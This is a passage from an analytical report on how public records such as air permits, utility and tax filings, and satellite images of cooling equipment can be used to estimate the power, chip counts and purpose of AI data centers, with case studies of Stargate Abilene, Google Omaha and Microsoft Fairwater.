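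Cleanview relied more on records that agencies had already put online. Virginia publishes a list of air permits issued to data centers. Texas has a searchable database for Title V, the federal operating-permit program for large polluters, and California counties post their environmental reviews. In the Texas database, Cleanview found 312 pages on OpenAI's Stargate project in Abilene. They were filed under the name Longhorn Data Center, so a search for only "OpenAI" or "Stargate" might have missed them. Meta has also used a different name, Wildcat LLC, for one of its projects.

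Finding one project often led Cleanview's team to others. A permit might name a developer whose website advertised another 20 projects, since some developers promote their sites to attract tenants, though others conceal theirs. The team also searched the local news in each city and county where it found a data center. Cleanview now starts its record of each campus it tracks with a public document, such as an air permit, building permit, rezoning or utility filing, and then uses satellite images to see when construction begins.

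This approach works well for the half-known sites described earlier, where the public knows about the building but not who uses it. It depends on honest applications, however, so a search for data centers would miss one whose owner described it as a factory or never applied for a permit.

### From generators to megawatts

Once an analyst has a list of generators, the next step is to estimate how much electricity the site uses. Business Insider used a simple formula. It assumed that a data center's peak use is 50% to 80% of its total generator capacity, and that its average use is half its peak. For a site with 60 generators of 3 MW each:

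- Generator capacity: 60 × 3 MW = 180 MW
- Peak use: 50% to 80% of 180 MW = 90 to 144 MW
- Average use: half of that = 45 to 72 MW

The formula assumes that a data center uses less electricity than its generators could supply, because owners buy spares and often leave room to grow. This is reasonable for a survey of more than a thousand ordinary data centers, where some of the errors should cancel out, but riskier for a single site. Amazon objected to the method, and permits can overstate electricity use because a company may get permission for generators that it installs years later or never.

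For AI sites, the greater risk is an estimate that is too low, because the formula assumes that average use is half of peak use, and large AI sites average more than that. Our example 200 MW site has 75 generators, which provide 225 MW of backup. The formula gives a peak of about 112 to 180 MW, which is slightly too low, and an average of 56 to 90 MW. We assumed that the site averages 140 MW, so even the top of the range misses more than a third of its consumption.

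The estimate will be far too low if the owner backs up only part of the site. Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes far below peak demand, increasingly so at the largest AI data centers. One likely reason is that a training run can save its progress regularly and resume after a power cut. The owner might back up the cooling pumps, storage and network but decide that tens of megawatts of extra generators aren't worth the money. If our site backed up only 60 MW of its load with 20 generators, the formula would put its peak at 30 to 48 MW, less than a quarter of the real figure.

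So the formula works worst at the sites most relevant to this report. A large number of generators is good evidence that a data center is large, but having few generators is only weak evidence that it is small.

### Abilene's permits grew after construction began

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which the developer Crusoe built for OpenAI, shows the limits of permits as evidence. According to Floodlight, construction began in the summer of 2024, before OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate in January 2025. In 2024 the developers obtained minor air permits for 10 gas turbines and 62 diesel generators. These permits, which Texas calls "permits by rule" and "standard permits", require no environmental study, public notice or comment period, and agencies usually grant them for things like dry cleaners and gas stations.

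The following year, the developers applied for their first major permit, covering 41 more turbines and 18 more generators. The application requires an extensive environmental review and a public comment period, and the developers must fit the additional turbines with the best available pollution controls. The application was still pending when Floodlight published its investigation. By then the first ten turbines were in place, about 500 yards from a neighbor who had learned of the project only after construction started.

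Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), told Floodlight that the developers should have put everything in one application. EPA policy is to assess a project as a whole, and its handbooks use the term "sham permits" for minor permits that precede major ones. James Doty, who monitored air quality for Texas for nearly 30 years, doubted that the expansion was a last-minute decision. In May 2025 the developers were circulating promotional material that said they had contracts for 1.2 GW of power by the end of that year. This doesn't prove that they had planned all 51 turbines from the start, since developers often build in phases and add equipment when they find customers. Whatever the reason for the later expansion, an analyst should treat a first permit as the minimum size of a project.

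In this case, the minimum was far too low. The ten turbines have a combined capacity of 360 MW, less than a third of the 1.2 GW in the promotional material. The diesel generators give an even lower estimate. If all 80, including the 18 from the second application, are of Virginia's average size, 2.5 MW, their combined capacity would be 200 MW. Business Insider's formula would then give a peak of 100 to 160 MW, at most 13% of the advertised power.

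The permits allow the turbines to run continuously, but Crusoe told Floodlight that they would serve only as backup. In *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Epoch AI instead expected the campus to rely on gas power at first and add a grid connection as it grew. The permits are compatible with both plans, so an analyst would need other evidence, such as thermal images or fuel records, to learn how much the turbines ran.

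Abilene is one of many such cases. Floodlight counted at least 38 data centers in Texas that had received minor permits for on-site power sources since 2024. Together they can operate more than 2,100 diesel generators, or about 55 each on average. The news site Oil & Gas Watch, citing a report by the Environmental Integrity Project, says companies building large gas plants for data centers have also applied for standard permits meant for much smaller polluters.

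This practice makes it harder for neighbors to discover sites in time, but it has less effect on an analyst who knows where to look. Floodlight reconstructed Abilene's history from the permits, since the agency had kept records of the turbines and generators even though it hadn't notified the public. The analyst mainly loses detail and early notice. A major permit would provide a public notice, a longer technical file and perhaps objections from opponents, all before approval. The analyst has to search for a minor permit and may find it only after construction has started.

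### Building, zoning, water and tax records

Zoning records can precede the air permit. A developer who chooses farmland may need the county to rezone it for industrial use, usually at a public meeting. The county may ask for a map of the buildings, a noise study and a traffic estimate. Cleanview found several projects because a local reporter had attended such a meeting. It also found an official list of planned projects in New Albany, Ohio, which has many data centers. But officials may not know who will use the site, or may be unable to say. Floodlight reports that many developers ask local governments to sign nondisclosure agreements.

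Building permits come later and tend to be more specific, typically giving the address, contractor, floor area and estimated cost of the work. Electrical permits may show the switchgear, transformers and battery systems inside the site, which satellite images can't show. These permits can help check whether an announced expansion has begun, because a developer has less reason to pay for detailed drawings of a building it doesn't intend to build. Floor area alone is a poor guide to power use, since a hall of AI chips can use many times more electricity than an ordinary server hall of the same size.

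What water records reveal depends on how the owner cools the chips. Cooling towers remove heat by evaporating water, and their specifications can reveal how much heat the owner expects. Epoch AI found a permit document for Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, that gave the cooling system's capacity as 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry's standard conversion is 3 gallons per minute for each cooling tower "ton", which removes 4,396 watts of heat, so the system can remove about 212 MW. This makes the water paperwork nearly as informative as an electricity record.

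Most of that water recirculates through the towers, so a utility's water bill shows only what the site uses up, mainly by evaporation. Evaporating one liter carries away about 2.4 megajoules of heat. Our site gives off an average of 140 MW of heat, or 140 megajoules per second, so cooling it entirely by evaporation would take about 58 liters per second. That is 5 million liters (1.3 million gallons) a day, enough that the local water supplier would want an agreement before supplying it. But the owner could instead use air-cooled chillers, which work more like large household air conditioners and need little or no water. Abilene has this kind of chiller. High water use can therefore help confirm a large cooling load, but we can infer almost nothing about a site's size from low water use.

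Tax records can be more revealing, since the developer is asking the government for money. In a tax abatement, a local government agrees to collect less property tax in return for a project. The agreement usually identifies the company and the land, and sets a minimum investment and a deadline. Epoch AI used an abatement agreement to research Crusoe's Goodnight data center in Texas.

The investment figure can make the site look much smaller than it is. By Epoch AI's averages, roughly two-thirds of our site's $6 billion cost would go to servers and networks. A landlord whose tenant brings its own chips might promise only the other third, about $2 billion. The figure may also be a legal minimum that the developer expects to exceed.

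These records are local, so their quality varies from one county to the next. Some governments post complete files online, while others make people request them or visit an office. Epoch AI regards permits as one of the most reliable sources on future plans, but notes that owners change the size and schedule of their projects and that some sites have no permit documents online. Quality and access are even less consistent abroad, where disclosure rules vary more.

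### Data centers with their own power plants

Connecting a data center to the grid can now take as long as seven years, according to Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid*. Some developers avoid the wait by generating their own electricity at the site, for example with gas turbines or engines.

Vantage brought in eight gas turbines to power a data center in Virginia after the local utility said that a grid connection would take many years. The turbines have powered the site since September 2025. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reported in June 2026 that they ran at all hours and supplied all of the site's electricity, though Vantage planned to connect to the grid eventually.

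A site that generates its own power and has no grid connection may have no load study, service agreement or utility meter, but it does need an air permit for turbines that run all year. The capacity of those turbines is a better guide to the site's electricity use than the capacity of emergency diesel generators. If the turbines are the only power source, the site can't use more than they produce. The real load will be lower, because the owner needs spare turbines for repairs and breakdowns.

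The plant's fuel supply also creates records. Suppose our site runs on turbines that turn 35% of the gas's energy into electricity. To supply an average of 140 MW, they would burn 400 MW of gas, or about 32 million cubic feet a day. A plant of that size will probably need its own branch from a major pipeline, with land agreements and sometimes state or federal approval. Interstate pipelines must also post daily figures for the gas scheduled at their delivery points, so an analyst might follow a plant's fuel use almost as it happens. Pipelines that stay within one state, including many in Texas, generally don't have to post these figures.

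Gas supply and air permits can also delay projects. New Mexico blocked a pipeline meant to fuel the 2.45 GW plant at another OpenAI site, and Cleanview thinks the project will probably miss its 2027 target. In New Jersey, Nebius, which is building computing capacity for Microsoft, has struggled to get an air permit for a 400 MW plant. Seven of the nine batches of computing power it owes Microsoft depend on that plant. A developer that tries to avoid the grid queue may therefore face a slower and more public dispute about pollution.

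The name on the permit may belong to a power company with no obvious link to AI. In November 2026, Texas gave VoltaGrid permission to install 620 gas engines with a capacity of 2,582 MW. Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* reports that they will power Stargate Frontier, a campus in Shackelford County that Vantage, the landlord, is building for OpenAI. VoltaGrid's first permit covered only 210 engines and 709 MW, less than half of what the campus needs, so, as in Abilene, it gave a poor idea of the full project.

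An air permit can reveal a power plant without identifying who will use its electricity, but analysts can sometimes find the user by combining records. AFP's *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026) describes how Cleanview linked a 7.5 GW gas plant in Texas to Amazon. The plant received its air permits in January 2026. Amazon got construction permits in early August, and satellite images showed that clearing had begun at the site named in the air permit records. Amazon confirmed the link when Cleanview asked.

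### How common is on-site generation?

In early 2026, Cleanview counted 46 data centers that planned to generate their own power, with a combined capacity of 56 GW, or roughly 30% of all planned data center capacity in the United States. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports that two-thirds of the giant data centers proposed in 2025 would need grid power alone, leaving about a third with other arrangements. The two results are broadly similar but not directly comparable, because Uptime's is a share of projects and Cleanview's is a share of megawatts.

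The plans have grown quickly since then. *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Cleanview's total reached about 90 GW in June and had passed 100 GW by October. In March, the research firm BloombergNEF counted 114 GW of planned on-site gas power worldwide, with almost 90% of the projects in the United States, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). By November it was tracking 181 GW of gas plants proposed alongside data centers, including 165 GW in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026). The gap between the two firms' totals suggests that they use different criteria for which plants to count, for instance in how they treat gas plants that also supply the grid.

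Much less capacity is operating. In June 2026, developers had built four such data centers with a combined capacity of 2 GW, including 1.5 GW at SpaceXAI's two Colossus sites. Cleanview expected the total to reach 2.8 to 3.2 GW by the end of the year. By October, Thomas was reporting that operating capacity had nearly doubled since June, which would put it close to 4 GW, and that capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled. This growth is faster than Cleanview expected, but operating capacity would still be less than 4% of what developers have announced. Cleanview's June forecast for the end of 2027 ranged from 5 GW if many projects were delayed to 13 GW if every project with a tenant opened on time.

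Air permits help separate serious plans from announcements. Data centers in Texas now have permits for about 26 GW of on-site gas power, compared with 474 GW of requests to connect to the state's main grid. A permit application requires a site and a specific set of engines, so it takes more work than a speculative request for grid power. But a permit doesn't guarantee construction. Fermi America planned what it called the world's largest private power grid near Amarillo, with 141 turbines, and its website described the project as under construction. Satellite images in June 2026 showed that there had been no noticeable activity for months, because Fermi had not signed a tenant and couldn't raise the money without one.

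Turbines can also start running before the paperwork is in order. SpaceXAI trucked mobile turbines to Memphis in 2024, and the NAACP, a civil rights group, has since sued the company, accusing it of operating turbines unlawfully across the state line in Mississippi. If a developer can get trailer-mounted turbines and is willing to risk a lawsuit, an analyst who relies on permits may learn about the power plant later than nearby residents do.

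## How are these records turned into an estimate of computing power?

A permit lists generators or cooling towers and a load request gives megawatts, but none of the records described so far gives the number of chips, so anyone using them has to calculate a site's computing power. Epoch AI does this for the sites in its database and publishes its formulas, so outsiders can repeat the calculations. It first estimates IT power, often from the cooling equipment. Then it works out which chips the owner has probably installed and how many of them that much power can run.

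### From cooling fans to IT power

The owner has to install enough cooling to remove the heat from the whole load. At a large AI site, much of the cooling equipment stands on the roof or beside the building, where it is visible in satellite images. An analyst can count the fans in images with a resolution of 30 centimeters per pixel or better.

Epoch AI took manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model to them. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. The prediction then goes into two formulas:

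- IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- Total power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, and is between 1 and the peak PUE. Peak PUE compares power capacities and tends to be slightly higher than a PUE averaged over time, because cooling uses the most power on hot summer days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has evidence of a different value.

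The second formula can also be used in reverse. At one site in the database, a notice about a transmission line described a 100 MW expansion due in July 2027. Epoch AI assumed that the whole expansion was for the site's fifth building and estimated that building's IT power at 83 MW (100 MW divided by 1.2).

### Google's cooling towers in Omaha

Epoch AI illustrates its cooling model with a building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. A satellite image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From these, the model estimates 210.5 MW of cooling. Epoch AI notes that this almost exactly matches the permit figure from the previous section, which converts to 212 MW.

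However, that permit figure of 144,480 gallons of water per minute covers two buildings. NDEE's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), a draft permit document from Nebraska's environmental agency, lists 14 towers, seven at each building. Each tower has two cells, and each cell circulates 5,160 gallons per minute, so all 28 cells circulate 144,480. One building therefore has half that flow, or about 106 MW of cooling.

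Either the model overestimated the building's cooling by a factor of two, or Epoch AI put the total for two buildings under a picture of one. The second seems more likely. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, its current entry for the site, lists 79 MW of IT power for each building, far less than 210 MW of cooling would support. Even 106 MW of cooling is a third more than 79 MW, and overhead should add at most a fifth. One spare tower out of seven could explain the rest.

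The generators in the same permit file also support the smaller number. At full load, the 81 main generators at the two buildings can burn 2,016 million British thermal units of fuel an hour, which releases 591 MW of heat. Assuming they turn 40% of that heat into electricity, they can supply 236 MW, or 118 MW per building. This is enough for a building with 79 MW of IT power, which would need about 95 MW in total at a peak PUE of 1.2, but far too little for a building that needed 210 MW of cooling.

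Epoch AI also lists this draft permit as its source for a similar data center elsewhere, so a wrong count of the buildings in Omaha could lead to a wrong figure for cooling per building at both sites.

### From megawatts to chips in Abilene

The chip model starts from the hardware. If an analyst knows the number and type of chips, the formula is:

- IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

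This calculation works like the earlier one for 100,000 H100s, but uses 1.14 instead of the round figure of 1.1 for networking and storage. Epoch AI trusts this formula more than the cooling model but can use it less often, because companies rarely publish their chip counts.

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene is an exception. The figure of 147 MW per building mentioned earlier was based on six estimates, some from direct reports of power capacity and others from the cooling and chip models. Epoch AI now puts the first two buildings at 288 MW in total, or 144 MW each (103 MW of IT power multiplied by the usual 1.4).

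The figure of 103 MW per building came from Crusoe, the developer. Oracle, which owns the chips, gave a matching figure in September 2026. According to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with a total of 618 MW, or 103 MW per building. The two companies may be repeating the same design figure, so the match is weaker evidence than two separate measurements would be.

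Crusoe (2025) said that each building could run "up to 50,000 NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s". This is ambiguous about the number of chips, because a GB200 is a module with two B200 AI chips and an NVL72 is a rack with 72 B200s. In Epoch AI's experience, people in the industry who use such phrases usually mean the number of B200 chips. Epoch AI estimates 50,400 B200s per building, or 700 full racks.

The power figures support this reading. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* gives 120 kW for each rack, while the supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood gives 140 kW for the same type of rack at a Microsoft site. Applying the formula to one Abilene building gives:

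- At 120 kW per rack: 700 × 120 kW × 1.14 = 96 MW of IT power
- At 140 kW per rack: 700 × 140 kW × 1.14 = 112 MW of IT power

Crusoe's 103 MW is between the two. If the company had meant 50,000 modules with two chips each, the building would need about twice as much power, which is more than the highest of the six estimates, 190 MW.

The last step is to convert the chips to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI compares chips by their maximum speed at 8-bit arithmetic, which it believes most leading developers use for training. Nvidia's data sheets normally give a speed that assumes the chip can skip half of the calculations, so Epoch AI halves it. That leaves about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for a B200 and 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> for an H100:

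- Speed of one building: 50,400 × 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> = 2.52 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second
- H100-equivalents: 2.52 × 10<sup>20</sup> ÷ 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> = about 127,000

Eight such buildings come to 1.02 million H100-equivalents, the total in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

Oracle's deliveries provide a check on the number of chips. Converge Digest's *Oracle Delivers Big AI Numbers but with Escalating Capex and Guidance Pressure* reports that the site had received more than 96,000 chips when only the first two buildings were close to ready. Epoch AI's estimate for those two is 100,800. In the quarter before its September call, Oracle delivered another 131,000 chips, which it said was 1.9 times the previous quarter's total. That implies about 200,000 over the two quarters, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 201,600 for the next four buildings.

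Epoch AI's cost estimate for Abilene, $31 billion, can't serve as another check, because it is the IT power multiplied by $38 billion per gigawatt. That $38 billion consists of $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Dividing by 1.14 converts this to $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so the cost per gigawatt has changed little.

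The cost model is more useful in reverse, to estimate power from construction cost. If a landlord commits to $2 billion of construction in a tax agreement, and the tenant supplies the chips, the model implies about 167 MW of IT power. This is only a first guess, because actual costs vary a lot with land, labor and the owner's plans.

An estimate in H100-equivalents also doesn't show how much training has taken place. To get the total FLOP that customer screening would measure, an analyst would have to multiply the site's maximum speed by the time it ran and by the share of that maximum it achieved. If one Abilene building ran for 90 days at 40% of its maximum speed, it would perform about 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The 90 days and the 40% are assumptions, and neither figure appears in a permit or a load request.

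### When no record names the chips

For most sites, nobody has disclosed the hardware. Epoch AI then infers it from the owner and the date. It estimates which chips each company has been buying and assumes that they start work one quarter after the sale. A Microsoft data center that opened by the second quarter of 2025 would get Nvidia B200s. A Google data center operating in the first quarter of 2026 would get a mix of two generations of Google's own chips, TPU v6e and TPU v7. The number of chips follows by rearranging the earlier formula:

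- Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × 1.14)

Server overhead is the power of the whole server divided by the power of its AI chips. For non-Nvidia chips, Epoch AI lacks equally good specifications, so it replaces the last two factors with a combined factor of 1.74, taken from an Nvidia server.

A building's opening date can greatly change the estimate. Epoch AI gives every building at Google's Omaha site 79 MW of IT power. But it estimates 40,000 H100-equivalents for the first, which opened in 2024, 111,000 for the third, which it thinks opened in June 2026, and 401,000 for a fifth, which it expects in 2028. The tenfold increase comes from assumptions about Google's chips.

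A building's design can sometimes suggest which chips it houses. At Abilene, the later buildings have slightly larger chillers but are otherwise the same design. Epoch AI took this to mean that they hold the same number of servers, each using slightly more power, which suggests the B300, the B200's successor. The timing of the rise in B300 sales also fits that guess. Assuming B300s instead of B200s doesn't change the estimate in H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI assigns both chips the same 8-bit speed.

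A wrong guess can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the database, records a November 2026 revision to the estimates for Huawei's site in Wuhu, China. Epoch AI had assumed that the site held only Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. When it instead assumed a mix of three types of Huawei chip and Nvidia's H20, its estimate of the site's computing capacity fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents. Its estimate of IT power barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW.

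The same problem affects the 200 MW example site, which has 143 MW of IT power. It could run 100,000 H100s or, at Abilene's 2.04 kW per chip, 70,000 B200s, which would match 177,000 H100s in computing power. An analyst who doesn't know who owns the site can't use the owner's past purchases to choose between the two.

### How large are the errors?

Epoch AI has published more about the accuracy of its IT power estimates than about its guesses at chip types. Judging by manufacturers' specifications, real cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large in practice. It says its estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it knew the true cooling capacity. Omaha appears to be one of them, and if so, that result depends on the 210.5 MW covering both buildings.

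In other cases, Epoch AI had a reference value, such as an estimate of IT power from the number of chips. The cooling model's results were between 77% and 118% of these values. The model is probably less accurate at new sites, because Epoch AI tuned it using the same reference data, which covered only a handful of sites. The largest error was higher before this tuning. The reference values can also be wrong.

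Epoch AI's broader error figure is therefore a better guide for a new site. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 143 MW, that means an 80% chance that the true value is between 102 and 200 MW.

Uncertainty about the chips widens the range further. If the example site had only 102 MW and ran H100s, it would hold about 71,000 of them. If it had 200 MW and ran B200s, it would have the computing power of nearly 250,000 H100s. For an analyst who knew neither the chips nor the exact power, the highest estimate would therefore be about 3.5 times the lowest, even before considering other types of chip. An analyst could still distinguish a very large site from an ordinary server hall, but could not tell whether an owner had slightly exceeded a limit.

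### Fans of the wrong kind, and no fans at all

These ranges depend on the analyst correctly identifying the cooling equipment. At Fairwater, Microsoft's data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, Epoch AI once mistook rows of large fans beside the building for cooling towers, when they belonged to air-cooled condensers. As a result, its model gave an estimate of 1.5 GW, which is implausible for a building of that size.

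Both kinds of equipment have big fans, but cooling towers evaporate water, so each fan can remove much more heat. Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter* (2025) describes a closed loop in which 172 fans, each 20 feet across, cool hot water from the servers without evaporating any. Omaha's permit works out to about 7.6 MW of cooling per fan. If Microsoft's fans removed as much heat, 172 of them would handle 1.3 GW, or about 1.6 GW after allowing for their larger size. This nearly reproduces Epoch AI's mistake. The close match also suggests that the model's figure for one of Omaha's fans would be around 7.5 MW rather than 15 MW, which supports the idea that the 210.5 MW covers two buildings.

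Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the first building's IT power at 369 MW. The mistaken figure was three or four times too high, depending on whether it included power for cooling. Epoch AI no longer lists the cooling model among its methods for this site.

Standard Amazon data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. An analyst who searches only for fans could therefore overlook a large Amazon site, although Epoch AI has found some by recognizing the shape of the buildings. Epoch AI has to base its estimates for these data centers on other evidence because its cooling model doesn't cover them. It expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space.

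### What permits and satellite images can correct

Permits are the best way to identify equipment that an analyst has mistaken for something else or can't see. Cooling towers release droplets containing dissolved minerals, so an air permit can list them as a source of pollution. At Omaha, the towers account for about 5 of the 7.5 tons of particles that the site may emit each year. If an air permit for a site like Fairwater listed every generator but no cooling towers, the analyst would have reason to doubt that the big fans were cooling towers. For an Amazon building without visible fans, electrical or generator permits can give at least a rough idea of the load.

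Permits can also reveal an expansion before construction starts. In May 2026, satellite images of Omaha showed empty land where Epoch AI expected the fourth and fifth buildings. In July, the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment's public notice *Westwood Solutions LLC* listed 24 more proposed cooling towers and 76 more proposed main generators. Westwood Solutions is the company named on Google's permits. At seven towers per building, 24 would be enough for three more buildings, although the notice doesn't list the towers by building.

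Satellite images are better at showing what the owner has installed. An earlier construction permit for Omaha allowed 176 main generators, but the first two buildings have only 81. An analyst who assumed that all the permitted generators were running would have overestimated the site's backup power by more than a factor of two. Images can also show that plans have changed. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW of total power for four buildings by late 2027, but called this estimate more speculative than most. By May 2026, images showed that Microsoft had regraded part of the land for a different layout with nine more buildings. Epoch AI now expects 11 buildings in all, with 2.3 GW of IT power by 2028.

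Opening dates in official filings need the same check. According to a regulatory filing, Abilene's fourth building was due by March 2026. It looked complete in images taken that month, but fewer cars stood beside it than beside the first two, which suggested crews were still getting it ready. In April, Oracle said 200 MW was operational, enough for only two buildings. Epoch AI estimates that the third and fourth opened in late May.

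Satellite images can also show that a site is running. Epoch AI used the water vapor above cooling towers to confirm that four buildings at one site were operating. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* describes colored streaks over many of the fans at a Meta data center in Utah. These streaks appear in satellite images when the fan blades are moving. Neither clue shows how hard the chips are working. Permits and images usually cannot correct a wrong guess about which chips are inside, so analysts mostly depend on the companies for that information.

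## Can the records tell a training site from other large electricity users?

Epoch AI could calculate the number of chips at Abilene because it already knew that the site was an AI data center. An analyst looking for an unannounced private training site may start with only a 200 MW load request from a company with an uninformative name, which could come from any of several very different businesses. Electricity and permit records can often narrow the possibilities to a data center. They are much less useful for identifying the chips inside, and they almost never show that someone is training a model there.

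### From a large load to a named developer

The analyst has to support four separate claims, and each one needs different evidence.

| Claim | Records that support it | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The site will use a lot of electricity | Service agreement, substation plans, permits for gas turbines | The request is speculative or a duplicate |
| It is a data center | Air permit for dozens of generators, building plans, images of cooling equipment | It is a Bitcoin mine or a factory with similar equipment |
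| It holds AI chips | Company statements, supplier documents, electrical plans with very high power per rack | It holds ordinary cloud servers |
| A particular organisation trains models there | Company statements, leases, contracts | The site only runs finished models, or someone else rents the chips |

Each claim assumes that the ones above it are true, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose the analyst is 95% sure that the load is real, 90% sure that such a load is a data center, 70% sure that such a data center holds AI chips, and 50% sure that a particular company trains models on them. The chance that all four are true is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.50, or about 30%. These percentages are invented, but the last two would probably be the lowest for most unannounced sites.

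### Bitcoin mines, smelters and chip factories

A data center's electricity use is high and nearly constant. Its servers run day and night, whereas an office building uses much more electricity during the day. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce international AI agreements, notes that many other customers have similarly flat demand, including cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges.

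Cryptocurrency mines are the hardest of these to rule out. A mine is a building full of specialised chips that repeat one kind of calculation to earn Bitcoin or another digital currency. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2024 count by the US Energy Information Administration that identified 137 US mining sites with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW. The sites averaged 75 MW and the largest had up to 500 MW, so the 200 MW example site would fit within this range. Together, the mines had about half the combined power capacity of all 96 AI sites in Epoch AI's worldwide database.

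A Bitcoin mine can also look like an AI data center from above. In December 2025, the thermal-imaging company SatVu (2025) released a satellite image of a mine in Rockdale, Texas, showing heat from its cooling systems and substations. The company didn't name the operator, but Rockdale is home to Riot Platforms' mine, which uses 700 MW according to Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. SatVu's press release calls the mine a "data centre", which is reasonable for a building full of computers. An analyst who saw only the image might also call it a data center and then wrongly assume that it held AI chips.

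Other records can help tell a cryptocurrency mine from an AI site. A miner that loses power loses only the income from those hours, so it has little reason to buy many diesel generators. An air permit for 75 generators is therefore good evidence that a site is not a mine. A permit for very few generators is less informative, because the largest AI sites are also installing less backup power. Many miners switch off when electricity is expensive, which would show up in hourly meter readings. A site correctly identified as a mine can later become an AI site, because the company can replace its mining machines with AI chips while keeping the same substation and grid connection.

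Industrial plants are usually easier to recognize, at least when the owner fills in the forms honestly. A smelter's air permit has to cover fumes from making metal, and a chip factory's has to cover acids, solvents and special gases. A data center's permit mostly lists engines and perhaps cooling towers. The air permit is most useful for identifying chip factories, because they can have substations, large cooling equipment and backup generators similar to a data center's.

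### Cloud sites and inference sites

Once the analyst has established that a site is a data center, they must still find out what kind. In *Compute at Scale*, a survey of the data center industry, Pilz and Heim (2023) wrote that it can be hard to distinguish AI clusters from general-purpose ones without knowing the hardware, since companies house both in similar buildings and use comparable servers. Pilz and Heim had to study all data centers together because the industry did not separate AI data centers from others at the time.

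The best clue is the power supplied to each rack. The racks at Abilene draw 120 to 140 kW each, more than ten times as much as a typical server rack. If a permit shows a small number of racks each drawing that much, the owner is almost certainly installing AI chips or other hardware that uses as much power.

The size of the whole site is weaker evidence. According to Pilz and Heim, a typical new data center in 2023 had about 20 MW, a tenth of the example site's capacity. But they estimated that there were already about 140 data centers above 100 MW, and big technology companies had built most of the large ones for cloud services and other internet businesses. A 200 MW data center is more likely than a 20 MW one to be an AI site, but it could still be used mostly to store photos and run websites.

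Telling training from inference is harder still, because the same chips can do both. Pilz and Heim found that companies typically used their training clusters for inference as well, and that data centers used only for AI training were uncommon. A developer could train a model for two months and then use the same machines to serve customers, without needing a new permit or changing the substation or cooling equipment. So a permit can show that a site is able to train large models, but not that it is doing so.

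A site's location is weak evidence of whether it is used for training. Services such as voice assistants need to respond quickly, which favors data centers near users, while training can happen almost anywhere. But developers also choose remote sites for cheap land and available power, whatever they plan to run there.

### How the signs fade as sites get smaller

The problem gets worse for small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten compared sites with computing power equal to 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100s. They assumed round figures of about 10 MW, 1 MW and 0.1 MW for the sites' power use. By the earlier calculation for the example site, 10,000 actual H100s would need nearly 19 MW including cooling, though newer chips need less power for the same computing capacity.

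A 10 MW site is expected to have tall cooling towers on the ground or a large water-cooled chiller plant, equipment that makes economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. The building might cover just 2,000 square meters, and cooling towers are rare on buildings that small. Among US commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters, 43% have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

Because the United States has millions of commercial buildings, that 3% still implies that tens of thousands of the smaller ones have a cooling tower. Koopmanschap and Barten's argument therefore works only if analysts can distinguish a data center's tall array from the compact units on other buildings' roofs, and only if the data center has visible cooling towers, which Abilene and Amazon's standard buildings do not.

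At 1 MW, the cooling equipment no longer distinguishes a data center from other buildings. Manufacturers' designs for data centers of this size use air-cooled chillers, long boxes that also sit on or beside hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. Many of these places also have steady electricity demand, because they run refrigerators or medical equipment around the clock.

A 0.1 MW data center fits in a 12-meter shipping container. Its cooling units resemble the packaged air conditioners on 43% of US commercial buildings, and millions of ordinary businesses each use a similar amount of electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nothing distinctive remains visible from outside. Other sources of information also become scarcer, since a small site has fewer employees and attracts less public attention.

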